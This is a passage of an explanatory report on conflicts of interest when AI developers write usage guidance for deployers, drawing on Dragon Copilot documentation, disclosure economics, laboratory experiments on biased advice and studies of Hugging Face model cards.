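# Conflicts of interest when AI developers write the usage guidance for deployers

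## Who writes the guidance, and where the conflict of interest lies

A hospital, school, employer or government agency that adopts an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually learns from the company that sells it what the system is for, where it fails and how to use it safely. The company is the developer, the organisation adopting the system is the deployer, and the people who work with it, such as a hospital's doctors, are its users. Usage guidance means the documents and courses that give deployers and users this information. The developer has a conflict of interest when it writes this guidance because frank advice about a product's faults can reduce sales, although a reputation for hiding faults can reduce them too.

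### One system, from developer to patient

AI note-taking tools, which record a clinician's conversation with a patient and draft the medical note, are a useful example because so many hospitals have bought one. By mid-2025, 1,744 US hospitals had such a tool, nearly two-thirds of those that keep their records on Epic's software, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026). Microsoft sells one called Dragon Copilot and publishes several documents about it.

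At least two developers stand behind this product. In Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* the disclaimers cover both Dragon Copilot and the Azure OpenAI API, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. So OpenAI writes about the models, Microsoft writes about the product, and the hospital writes its own rules for staff. The documents typically end up on different desks:

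| Document | What it is | Likely reader when a hospital buys the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A document on one model: intended uses, test results, known limits | Engineers who build a product on the model |
| System card | A longer report, usually published at release, on a model together with its safeguards and safety tests | The same engineers, and outside researchers |
| Developer guide | Instructions for setting up a system, building on it and running it safely | The hospital's IT department and AI committee |
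| Usage policy | The developer's rules on what customers may and may not do | Lawyers and purchasing staff |
| Training course | Lessons for the people who will use the system | Clinicians |

Patients may see none of this. Microsoft suggests that customers share its note with the people a system affects, but it lets the hospital decide whether to do so and how to get a patient's consent to a recording.

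Companies use these names loosely. Meta introduced system cards in 2022, reasoning that a model card cannot describe a whole product, since the same image classifier might filter out harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, compares what the large companies publish. OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for new models, Google relies more on model cards, and Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes", which the paper treats as system cards under another name. The whitepaper on Dragon Copilot is one of these notes, and it also covers much of what a developer guide would.

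A longer chain between developer and deployer makes gaps in documentation harder to fill. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats for AI documentation and 22 empirical studies of their use. They point out that a team that finds a gap in a document can ask the people who built the model if they work at the same company. A team in another organisation often can't, so the missing information stays unknown.

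### What model cards were meant to contain

The model card, the oldest of these AI formats, came from people inside the industry. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They complained that trained models reached users with very little information about performance, intended uses or pitfalls. Errors in commercial face recognition, for example, had come to light only after the people they affected spoke up. The proposed card would be one or two pages long, with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that could change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, the developer would also list uses the model was unfit for, as warning labels on food and toys do.

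The central demand was that developers break results down by group, because an average can hide differences between groups. In the sample card for a program that detects smiles, Mitchell and colleagues showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other groups. A second sample card covered a tool for scoring abusive comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The tool's first version had performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the card showed those results beside the better ones of a later version. The developer's own staff published the poor results, though by then they could also report an improvement.

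Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to name the developer partly so that readers could infer "potential conflicts of interest". They conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, intended or not. They therefore wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards. But they allowed companies to withhold proprietary training data and did not require them to reveal their techniques.

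Developers have used that room in very different ways. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, compared two cards from Meta in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). For its first LLaMA model, Meta broke the training data down by source, with percentages, but for LLaMA 2 it described only a new mix of publicly available data. The agency complained that readers could not tell "obfuscation from unknowns". A reader who finds a blank in a card cannot know whether the developer hid the answer, never looked for it, or thought it unimportant.

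### Who drafts and who approves

According to Winecoff and Bogen, engineers and data scientists usually record the facts about data and models. Designers, researchers and product managers use those records to prepare public explanations, compliance staff use them to find and manage risks, and senior managers use them to decide whether to launch. The people who write the first draft often have little incentive to do it well, because documentation matters less than product work in their evaluations and promotions. Under time pressure, they reuse text about other systems or leave questions blank. Some gaps in usage guidance will therefore be unrelated to protecting sales.

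It is harder for outsiders to establish who approves the finished text. Samadi notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that Anthropic's policy on severe risks provides for executive approval and external review, but that policy deals with catastrophic harms, so it is a poor guide to how a company clears a document for hospital customers. Microsoft doesn't name the people who wrote or cleared its note on Dragon Copilot. The note looks like the work of several departments, because it contains a table of engineering tolerances, legal disclaimers, and a sentence calling the company's products "cutting-edge". But that is a guess from style, which can't show whether a lawyer or a marketer removed anything.

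### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

People who write advice have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose by what they recommend. The conflict exists before they write anything. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a conflict of interest when recommending surgery, even when surgery is the right treatment.

Bias is a consistent lean in the advice itself. A conflict of interest can cause it, but so can an honest mistake. For example, engineers who test a speech recogniser mostly on their own colleagues may overrate how well it works for everyone else, without any thought of sales. Fraud requires more, roughly a statement that its author knows is false and makes in order to deceive. Selective disclosure falls between honest error and fraud. The author says nothing false, but reports favourable facts and withholds unfavourable ones. Most of the suspicion about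 usage guidance concerns selective disclosure, which is hard to study because an outsider has to know what the developer knew.

### Four pressures on the author

The developer's obvious interest is in sales. In a data sheet for Dragon Copilot, Microsoft promises hospitals additional revenue, fewer denied insurance claims and better retention of doctors. A sales sheet from Microsoft (2025) describes healthcare safeguards "for accurate and safe AI outputs", but in the whitepaper Microsoft warns that accuracy and reliability "may vary and are not guaranteed". A lawyer could reconcile the two statements, but an executive who reads the sales sheet and a clinician who reads the whitepaper will come away with different ideas of the product.

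The disclaimer has a different aim, avoiding liability, which can make a document longer or shorter. A broad warning protects the developer if something goes wrong, but a precise one could become evidence that the company knew of a specific defect. Winecoff and Bogen think it plausible that staff avoid recording ethical harms for fear of legal or public-relations trouble, but they do not report it as a finding of the studies they reviewed.

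Rules encourage disclosure, at least of the items they list. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations typically prioritise documentation only when regulations require it or clients ask for it, and US federal agencies must now request specific documents from AI suppliers. But staff who write to satisfy a rule tend to include only what it requires, so a new kind of harm can go unrecorded until a regulator requires them to report it.

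Developers also need to keep their customers' trust. A hospital that discovers a fault its supplier never mentioned may not renew the contract and may tell other hospitals. Mitchell and colleagues thought developers would have a reason to fill in model cards properly because buyers would want to compare products. This incentive is real, but it should work best for faults that customers will notice anyway. Clinicians will find out within days that a note-taking tool struggles with background noise. They are much less likely to discover that it makes, say, twice as many errors with one accent as with another, since that takes a large and careful test. Microsoft's whitepaper is consistent with this. It lists noise, overlapping speech and unfamiliar accents as sources of error but gives no error rate for any accent. The omission may have an innocent explanation, since error rates vary with the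 room, the microphone and the medical specialty, and a single published figure could mislead.

### Three ways guidance can fall short

A developer can omit a risk from its guidance altogether. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) analysed ethics guidelines, earlier studies and ten model cards, and concluded that developers dwell on capability and reliability while neglecting matters such as fairness and user autonomy. Billing may be an example in the hospital case. Microsoft advertises extra revenue from Dragon Copilot, but its list of limitations contains nothing about billing. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) reports a change in billing at McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, after clinicians began using a tool from an unnamed vendor. Among 23 of them, the average share of returning patients' visits billed at the second-highest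 level rose from 60.9 to 64.7 percent, a change on the border of statistical significance. Fuller notes may have justified the higher bills, but an insurer might suspect overbilling, and a hospital would want to know about that before buying the tool.

A less visible fault is vagueness about mistakes that could hurt a patient. In the whitepaper, Microsoft candidly acknowledges "omitted findings or hallucinated details" in the draft notes, where "hallucinated" means invented by the model. But a hospital can't tell whether to expect such an error in one note out of ten or one out of a thousand. Microsoft names some of its measures, including word error rate and an accuracy score, and explains that its testers grade responses from 1 to 5, but it gives no results. The same document is exact about the conditions under which the product works. Recordings may last up to 75 minutes, the tool can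 distinguish two speakers, and network delay should stay under 200 milliseconds.

Finally, the developer can state a risk and pass responsibility for it to the deployer. In Microsoft's *Intended use cases*, a licensed member of the medical staff reviews and signs every output, the hospital works out its own legal obligations, and the reader bears the risk of using the document. Much of this is reasonable, because the clinician was in the room and is often the only person who can tell that the draft is wrong, and precedent already makes clinicians responsible for what enters the record. But the arrangement works only if clinicians can carry that responsibility. Biro (2026), in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, lists several obstacles: too little time, too little training as fact-checkers, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Microsoft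 also names automation bias as a concern in the whitepaper, yet its main safeguard against errors is careful reading by clinicians, whose attention the tool may weaken. Microsoft does give them some help, including access to the transcript and to earlier versions of the note.

### Why hospitals still depend on the developer

Even so, it isn't obvious that anyone else would be a better author. Developers know which model a product runs on, how they trained it and how it did in internal tests, and Biro judges vendors "best positioned" to describe such things. (One of Biro's co-authors is a machine-learning engineer at Suki, which sells a note-taking tool.) Vendors have less evidence about how clinicians catch errors on screen, and very little about effects on workload or billing, because hospitals hold those data. Ignorance could therefore explain Microsoft's silence on billing risks as easily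 as self-interest could, but it can't explain the company's silence on error rates, which it measures.

A hospital could run its own tests, but a thorough process can take almost a year from first design to full rollout, as it did at McLeod Health. Staff wrote 15 scripts for patient visits that included difficult accents and interruptions, and hospital leaders played the patients while vendors recorded. A panel of 25 evaluators then ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them, and were told to disregard any marketing they had received. Demonstrations for about 30 doctors and a 90-day pilot followed. The top-ranked notes scored 57 points, but McLeod chose a vendor whose notes scored 44 because doctors and technical staff preferred that product's additional features.

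Most hospitals check their AI in some way. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 82 percent of US hospitals using predictive AI (tools that estimate risks such as readmission) in 2024 had evaluated its accuracy, and 74 percent had evaluated it for bias. For all or most of their models, 71 percent had evaluated accuracy and 57 percent bias. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, in a survey that about half of them answered, and the figures don't cover note-taking tools. An earlier study, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, found that hospitals tested billing tools less than tools that predict risks to inpatients. Its researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative software as low-risk. Hospitals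 could easily treat note-taking software the same way.

Saying that a tool was "evaluated" can also mean very little. In a 2026 survey of 25 health-system executives, 92 percent said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before use. But Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that only 11 of the 25 had anywhere to test one, and that some found testing difficult when the AI was built into a vendor's larger platform. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) lists money, time and specialist staff as the main barriers to adopting AI. UPMC has its own interest, since it promotes a testing platform alongside the results, but Biro also doubts that most US healthcare organisations can test the underlying technology themselves. Small and medium-sized ones rely most on what vendors give them. Some vendors now also teach customers how to read that material. Nabla, which sells note-taking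 software, published *What is a model card?* (2026) as a primer for healthcare leaders.

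## When sellers disclose bad news: theory and laboratory experiments

A hospital that can't test a product itself has to decide how to interpret a gap in the documentation. Economists have studied a general version of this problem. Their best-known result, from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), is that a seller who can prove a product's quality will reveal it even when the quality is poor, because buyers will take silence as bad news. This result depends on several conditions that AI developers and their customers often don't meet.

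### Why sellers should disclose even bad news

In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or hide any of them but can't misreport them, because either a demonstration would expose the lie or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows the data exist and can see when some are missing.

Suppose five sellers have one product each, of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its quality at no cost. Buyers know this but can't tell which seller has which product, and they pay whatever they believe the quality to be. At first they value any silent seller's product at the average, 3. Sellers 4 and 5 can get more than that by proving their quality, so they do. The products of the remaining silent sellers, 1, 2 and 3, average 2, so buyers lower their offer to 2. Seller 3 can then get more by disclosing, so it does. That leaves sellers 1 and 2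 with an average of 1.5, so seller 2 discloses as well. Buyers can now work out that the only silent seller has the worst product, so seller 1 gains nothing by hiding it. Economists call this unravelling.

Sellers with good news disclose it so that buyers can tell them apart from the rest, which puts pressure on the others to disclose too, even if they aren't honest by temperament. This is probably the best commercial reason to expect candour from AI developers. If one company's note-taking software very rarely invented details, the company would want to publish the rate, and hospitals would start asking its competitors for theirs.

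Milgrom's result also covers vague statements. The salesman's report must be true, but it can be as loose as "the quality is at least 2". A buyer who reasons correctly treats it with "extreme skepticism" and assumes the lowest quality consistent with the statement, which here is 2. Vague wording, which is common in real model cards, should therefore gain a developer no more than silence would. But for this to hold, a hospital would have to read Microsoft's warning that accuracy "may vary" as an admission that accuracy can be terrible, and few customers seem likely to read it that way.

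### When some buyers trust a silent seller

Now suppose that 60 percent of buyers never draw the inference and still value a silent seller's product at 3. The other 40 percent reason correctly. Each seller deals with both kinds and earns the average of what they will pay. If sellers 1 and 2 are silent, the careful buyers offer 1.5, so a silent seller earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. Seller 3 still prefers to disclose. Seller 2 would earn only 2 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and so does seller 1. The unravelling stops before it reaches the bad products, which buyers most need to know about.

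The trusting buyers now pay 3 for products that are worth 1.5 on average. The careful buyers lose nothing, and if there are enough of them, they also protect the trusting ones. If fewer than a third of buyers were trusting, seller 2 would earn less than 2 by staying silent and would disclose. Only seller 1 would still stay silent, and the careful buyers would infer that its product is the worst. So the result requires many buyers, though not all, to be suspicious.

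### Other conditions that break the result

Even rational buyers can't make sellers disclose bad results if they don't know whether the sellers have any results. Suppose that half the sellers at each level of quality never tested their product and so have nothing to disclose. Their products average 3. Buyers can't distinguish these sellers from those hiding a bad result, so they make every silent seller the same offer. In the example that offer settles at about 2.57, so sellers who know that their product is a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. The US telecommunications agency raised the same problem with Meta's card for LLaMA 2. If a court could later demand the results, a developer that expects bad ones may also prefer not to run the test.

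Buyers must also be able to check sellers' claims. If sellers could lie freely, all five would claim a 5 and buyers would ignore them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), whose model Cain summarises in a doctoral dissertation, showed that advice becomes less useful as the adviser's interests diverge from the recipient's. Claims about AI tend to be more credible than unsupported assertions but less credible than proof. A developer would run a serious risk by inventing an accuracy score, but it chooses the test recordings, and a hospital can't repeat the test without them. Warranties, which Grossman also analysed, can substitute for proof because a seller that promises to pay for failures loses money on a bad product. Microsoft offers no such warranty on the accuracy of Dragon Copilot.

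Testing costs money as well. In a later survey of the theory, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), Milgrom asks whether this leads sellers to test and report too little or too much. If proof cost 0.75 in the example, sellers 3, 4 and 5 would still buy it. Seller 2 would have only 1.25 left after paying, so it would do better to stay silent and take 1.5. A small developer may therefore skip a large test, such as one comparing error rates across accents, without meaning to hide anything.

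Finally, real products have many qualities. Milgrom describes a version of the game in which the seller reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest. Buyers can allow for this if they know how much data there was, since the best three scores out of twenty are much weaker evidence than the same three scores would be if they were the only ones. But nobody has a complete list of what a note-taking tool might get wrong, and a buyer who has never thought of a risk won't notice that a document omits it.

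Li, Peitz and Zhao modelled that last problem with a monopolist whose product contains an ingredient that may harm health. Some customers don't know about the risk, and advertising the facts alerts them to it. The firm is more likely to disclose when its product is better, when more customers already know about the risk, and when advertising would alert fewer of those who don't. By this logic, a vendor has little reason to raise the billing risks of its software with a hospital that hasn't thought of them, even if its own product's risks are low.

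### Why liability rewards long, general warnings

In the cases discussed so far, the seller loses money whenever it discloses something unfavourable, but legal liability gives sellers a reason to disclose. Under US product-liability law, a company can owe damages for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. A seller concerned only with lawsuits would therefore mention every risk its lawyers could think of.

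It wouldn't necessarily describe those risks usefully. If all five sellers in the example print the same warning, buyers can't tell which product is worst and keep paying a price based on average quality. Seller 1 loses no sales by printing the warning and can point to it in court, whereas publishing an exact error rate would lose it sales. Cain reproduces a similar notice from the broker Charles Schwab, in which the firm said that it, its employees, its directors and its consultants "may have" positions in the securities it discussed. The notice was the same whether or not anyone at the firm held those securities. A court can also find a vague warning inadequate, however, so lawyers have some reason to be specific about severe and well-known dangers.

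Readers may largely ignore such warnings. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and gave them a suggested answer to each that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read a vague notice that the source of the suggestions might have been trying to sway them. Others read that the source wanted high answers, that it wanted low ones, or that the suggestions were random. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and none of the notices made a significant difference, so the experiment doesn't show that precise warnings work better than vague ones.

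### An experiment on silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a game very close to the example. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully to a second player, the receiver, or send nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, and both knew this. Players had a new, randomly chosen partner in each round.

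The main sessions, at Harvard Business School, had 324 participants, most of them undergraduates. Another 212 people played at New York University (NYU). The table shows how often senders reported each number in sessions where players switched roles and did not learn the true numbers between rounds.

| Number drawn | Reported at Harvard | Reported at NYU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 40% |
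| 3 | 78% | 86% |
| 4 | 93% | 98% |
| 5 | 93% | 97% |

Unravelling worked for high numbers but stopped near the bottom. Receivers suspected that unreported numbers were low, but still guessed too high on average. At Harvard, the unreported numbers averaged 1.80 and the average guess was 2.28. At NYU, the averages were 1.63 and 2.08.

Senders who drew a 1 gained most from staying silent. At Harvard, receivers guessed 1.53 on average when a sender reported a 1, and 2.28 when a sender stayed silent. Silence made almost no difference for senders who drew a 2. Even in a game this simple, some senders stayed silent by mistake. About a fifth of those who drew a 3 hid it, although reporting it would have raised the guess to about 3.

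In the paper's appendix, Jin and colleagues considered other reasons why receivers might guess too high. Risk aversion could explain very little, since it would have raised the best guess only from 1.62 to 1.67 in one version of the game. Kindness towards the sender didn't fit either, because when 26 players guessed again with no sender's earnings at stake, their guesses rose slightly, though with so few players the rise could be due to chance. Most likely, many receivers didn't think hard enough about why a sender would say nothing.

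Senders seem to have understood this. Their expectations about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and they withheld more when they expected more generous guesses. Receivers' guesses about unreported numbers improved when they learned the result of each round, falling by roughly 0.02 a round. Without that feedback, the guesses hardly changed. A hospital gets this kind of feedback about background noise, but seldom about error rates for different accents. A VoxEU article on the study recommends that governments help customers interpret missing information.

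### An experiment on advisers who admit their conflict

A hospital that reads a vendor's guidance knows that the vendor wrote it and profits from the sale, so it might be able to allow for the bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people allow for bias when a conflict of interest is disclosed, and whether disclosure changes the advice itself.

The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators had an adviser's written suggestion, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator knew this. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too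 high. For roughly half of that group, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed the adviser's incentive.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
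| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestions, a difference that could have been chance, while the suggestions rose by $4. The fall in estimators' earnings was on the border of statistical significance. Nearly everyone underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes landed closer to the truth, and the fall was clearer after Cain and colleagues corrected for this.

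Cain, Loewenstein and Moore proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest, and pursued both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers who expect readers to discount their advice may exaggerate more to compensate. They may also feel that exaggerating is acceptable once readers have been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

A follow-up in Cain's dissertation fixed several weaknesses in the first design. In it, 261 people estimated the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote their disclosures by hand. Advisers inflated their own estimates by $31,351 when the conflict was hidden and by $51,562 when they had to disclose it. Estimators discounted advice significantly more when the conflict was disclosed, but not enough, and they earned over a third less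 per house than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

### Replications and disagreements

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin-jar task online. Measured against unbiased advisers' private estimates, readers' estimates were off by $3.56 when the advice was unbiased, $4.85 when it was biased, and $6.49 when it was biased and the adviser had disclosed the conflict. Robertson simulated the advice from the averages in the original study, so the replication confirms that readers correct too little for bias but provides no new evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate.

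Robertson also asked some people to guess without any advice, and they missed the true value by $11.65 on average. So people who rejected the biased advice had no better basis for their guesses. A hospital that distrusts a vendor's accuracy claims but can't run its own test is in a similar position. Access to an unbiased adviser helped most in Robertson's experiments, although people were poor judges of when they needed one.

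Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure does less harm, or some good, when the setting includes feedback, sanctions or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020) review this disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is often unintentional, so readers who look only for lies will miss it. The argument is plausible, but Cain helped run the original study and so isn't a neutral judge.

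### From students to companies

Laboratory experimenters know what information each participant had. Jin and colleagues could see each number that a sender hid, and Cain and colleagues could compare each adviser's advice with the adviser's private estimate. Both teams could therefore tell whether someone was withholding information or did not have it. Cain and colleagues also assigned the incentives at random, so they could conclude that the incentives caused the exaggeration. Someone reading a system card from the outside cannot see what the developer knew or assign its incentives, and so cannot draw either conclusion.

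But the experiments can't show how much AI companies withhold. The players were anonymous and had only a few dollars at stake. A company has far more to gain from a sale, but it also has a reputation to protect, and lawyers and employees who may object to a misleading sentence. Deck and Tracy added reputation to the coin-jar game in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and concluded that rules requiring disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is more encouraging for buyers in a crowded market, such as note-taking software, than for a hospital whose records supplier has built the AI into a system the hospital can't easily replace.

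Professional buyers may be harder to mislead than students. Cain expects disclosure to work better for "savvy repeat players" such as institutional investors, experienced attorneys and managers in government agencies. A large hospital group with its own AI staff might qualify, but a small clinic probably doesn't. Professional training alone may not be enough. In a randomised trial that Robertson describes, Gabriel Silverman and colleagues (2010) gave physicians summaries of research on a new drug. Disclosing a conflict of interest did not significantly change how likely the physicians were to prescribe it.

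Receivers in the game about silence had an advantage over AI deployers because they knew that the sender had exactly one number to disclose. Hospitals rarely know what a developer has measured, so developers should find it easier than the senders did to stay silent without arousing suspicion.

### Patterns to look for in AI documents

If these incentives do shape usage guidance, the documents should show it in ways that outsiders can check.

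| Expected pattern | Reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers give numbers for strengths and general words for weaknesses | Few buyers assume the worst of a vague statement | Exact figures for unflattering results, published without outside pressure |
| Developers with good results on a measure publish them, and those with poor results leave the measure out | Good sellers gain by standing out, and poor ones can hide among the untested | Low scorers report the measure as often as high scorers |
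| Developers are franker about faults that users soon notice | Buyers learn from feedback, and hiding an obvious fault costs trust | Equal detail on faults that only a large test reveals |
| Warnings are long, general and similar from product to product | Liability punishes omissions, and a warning that every product carries costs no sales | Warnings that change with a product's test results |
| A company tells expert or sceptical readers more than it tells ordinary customers | Silence gains less when readers are suspicious of it | The same risks, in the same detail, for both audiences |
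| Developers disclose more once buyers know that a test exists | Buyers can then see what is missing | No change after a test becomes standard |

Most of these patterns could also have innocent causes. A developer may give no figure because the test was too expensive, or describe a weakness vaguely because nobody has agreed on how to measure it. Following one developer over time is more revealing. A company that reports a measure for one version of a model and drops it for the next clearly knew how to run the test and once thought the result worth publishing. It may have dropped the measure because newer models all score near the maximum. But if outside tests showed that a company tended to drop the measures on which its models had got worse, expense or not knowing how to run the test would not explain the omissions very well.

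## Which risks developers' documents state

Researchers have looked for some of these patterns by counting what developers write. The largest counts cover model cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share AI models. Anyone who uploads a model can attach a model card, and the site offers a template. Most cards mention no risks, but many of the people who write them have nothing to sell. Counts of what large companies publish are therefore a better test of commercial bias.

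### Model cards on Hugging Face

In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a model card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used a keyword search to see which sections of the cards developers had filled in. About 74 percent of the cards described the model's training. Only 17 percent had a section on limitations, 15 percent on evaluation, and 2 percent on environmental impact.

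Those figures suggest that developers would rather describe what they built than where it fails. But the most downloaded models had fuller cards, which is not what we would expect if developers left out limitations for fear of losing users. Among the top 100 models by downloads, 39 percent of cards had a section on limitations and 47 percent had one on evaluation. Many of these models came out of academic research, which may explain the difference.

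Some of the gaps probably exist because the sections take effort to write. Hugging Face's user research found that limitations and intended uses were the hardest sections to write. About 85 percent of the environmental sections came from software that builds a model and fills in part of the card automatically, so developers disclosed more when it took no work.

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial of whether a fuller card changes how many people download a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, which took about 40 minutes each. The team then compared the change in these models' weekly downloads with that of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 percent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26, they rose by about 2 percent, the same as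 in the comparison group, possibly because the test overlapped with Thanksgiving. The trial was too small to be conclusive, and it couldn't separate the effect of listing limitations from that of the rest of the card.

Disclaimers, such as a warning that a model is "not intended for production", appeared in 12 percent of all limitations sections but in 89 percent of those for the top 100 models. This result does look like a response to liability, since developers with many users have more to fear from misuse.

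### Blank templates and copied text

By July 2024 the number of cards had grown to 461,181. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, and found at least one in 64,116 cards, or 14 percent. In 52,983 of those, the author had left the site's template blank. Most of the others that stated no risk referred readers to another card. That left 9,668 cards that stated a risk, about 2 percent of all cards. Copying was common, and only 2,672 cards had risk sections with unique text.

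The same team applied its method to the cards from 2022 and found that 4,179 of them, or 13 percent, stated a risk. Over the next two years, the number of cards that stated a risk more than doubled, but the total number of cards rose fourteenfold. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of older ones, and that the people who adapt them reuse the original text. If so, the percentage may have fallen more because of the many minor uploads than because established developers became less frank.

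These counts are weak evidence of commercial bias because they don't separate companies from hobbyists. A student who uploads a class project and ignores the template has no sales to protect. If anything, the counts show how often people with no conflict of interest leave sections blank, and a company's blank sections would have to be judged against that rate.

### Which risks the cards mention

Rao and colleagues then asked which risks developers mention when they mention any. They had too many cards to read by hand, so they used GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to turn each risk section into a list of short phrases, such as "makes mistakes". The model then sorted the phrases into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The researchers ran the sorting three times and kept a category only if the model assigned it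 at least twice.

The researchers checked the model's work against human judgment. The risks it extracted matched theirs 90 percent of the time on a sample of 50 cards, and the categories it chose matched theirs 84 percent of the time on a sample of 50 risks. It also matched 83 percent of the labels that people had given to risks in the MIT repository. Many of the disagreements were debatable, since a risk can belong to two categories at once. The model's most common error was to put too many risks under malicious use, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain why developers' share in that category is so low. But differences of a few percentage points could easily result from errors.

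For comparison, Rao and colleagues used the MIT repository to represent researchers' concerns and the AI Incident Database to represent actual harm. In January 2025, the database held 869 incidents collected from news reports. The table shows five of the seven categories as a share of each source.

| Category | Developers' risk mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
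| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The cards mostly cover the other two categories. Discrimination and toxic content make up 44 percent of developers' mentions, compared with 27 percent of incidents, and technical failures and limitations make up 37 percent, compared with 24 percent of incidents. Developers who write about risk at all therefore disclose some unflattering faults in their models, but they say little about what people do with the models. Rao and colleagues attribute this to developers' work, which is building and testing models. It is still a problem for deployers. A hospital needs to know whether its clinicians will stop checking the draft notes, but fewer than one in a hundred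 mentions concern that kind of risk.

The gap for malicious use is the largest in absolute terms. In one recorded incident, criminals used fake videos to defraud immigrants in Canada of thousands of dollars. The card for one text-to-video model mentioned only that it "outputs realistic faces". A seller may have little reason to dwell on fraud, because the victims are usually not its customers. But developers also can't easily predict what strangers will do with a model. Researchers, who have no product to sell, underestimated this risk too, though by less.

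The comparison has two other weaknesses. The incident figures probably overstate malicious use and understate overreliance, because journalists write about fraud with fake videos but rarely hear about a clinician who signs a faulty note. A model card's mix of risks therefore shouldn't be expected to match them. Text pasted from one card to another also heavily influences the percentages in the developers' column, which are based on all 37,401 mentions. Only 3,588 remained after the researchers removed duplicate cards and repeated phrases.

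Rao and colleagues also found that many warnings were vague, such as "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly", while others were exact, such as a warning about texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Microsoft's note on Dragon Copilot also mixes precise operating limits with loosely described errors. Since this mixture is also common on a site full of free models, vague wording alone is weak evidence that an author was protecting sales.

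Puhlfürß examined far fewer cards, but several came from companies with products to promote, including OpenAI, Salesforce, Databricks and Perplexity. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, and the other five belonged to models popular on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten described the model's data, training or test results. None explained how the model reached its answers or how a person could override them. Advice on how users could reduce risks appeared only in the praised cards.

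Puhlfürß suggests that developers may regard model cards as marketing tools. That is plausible, but Puhlfürß didn't ask any developers, and ten cards are too few to generalise from. Some omissions also have an innocent explanation, since the means of overriding an answer are usually part of the finished product, and whoever builds it may be better placed to describe them.

### What large developers publish

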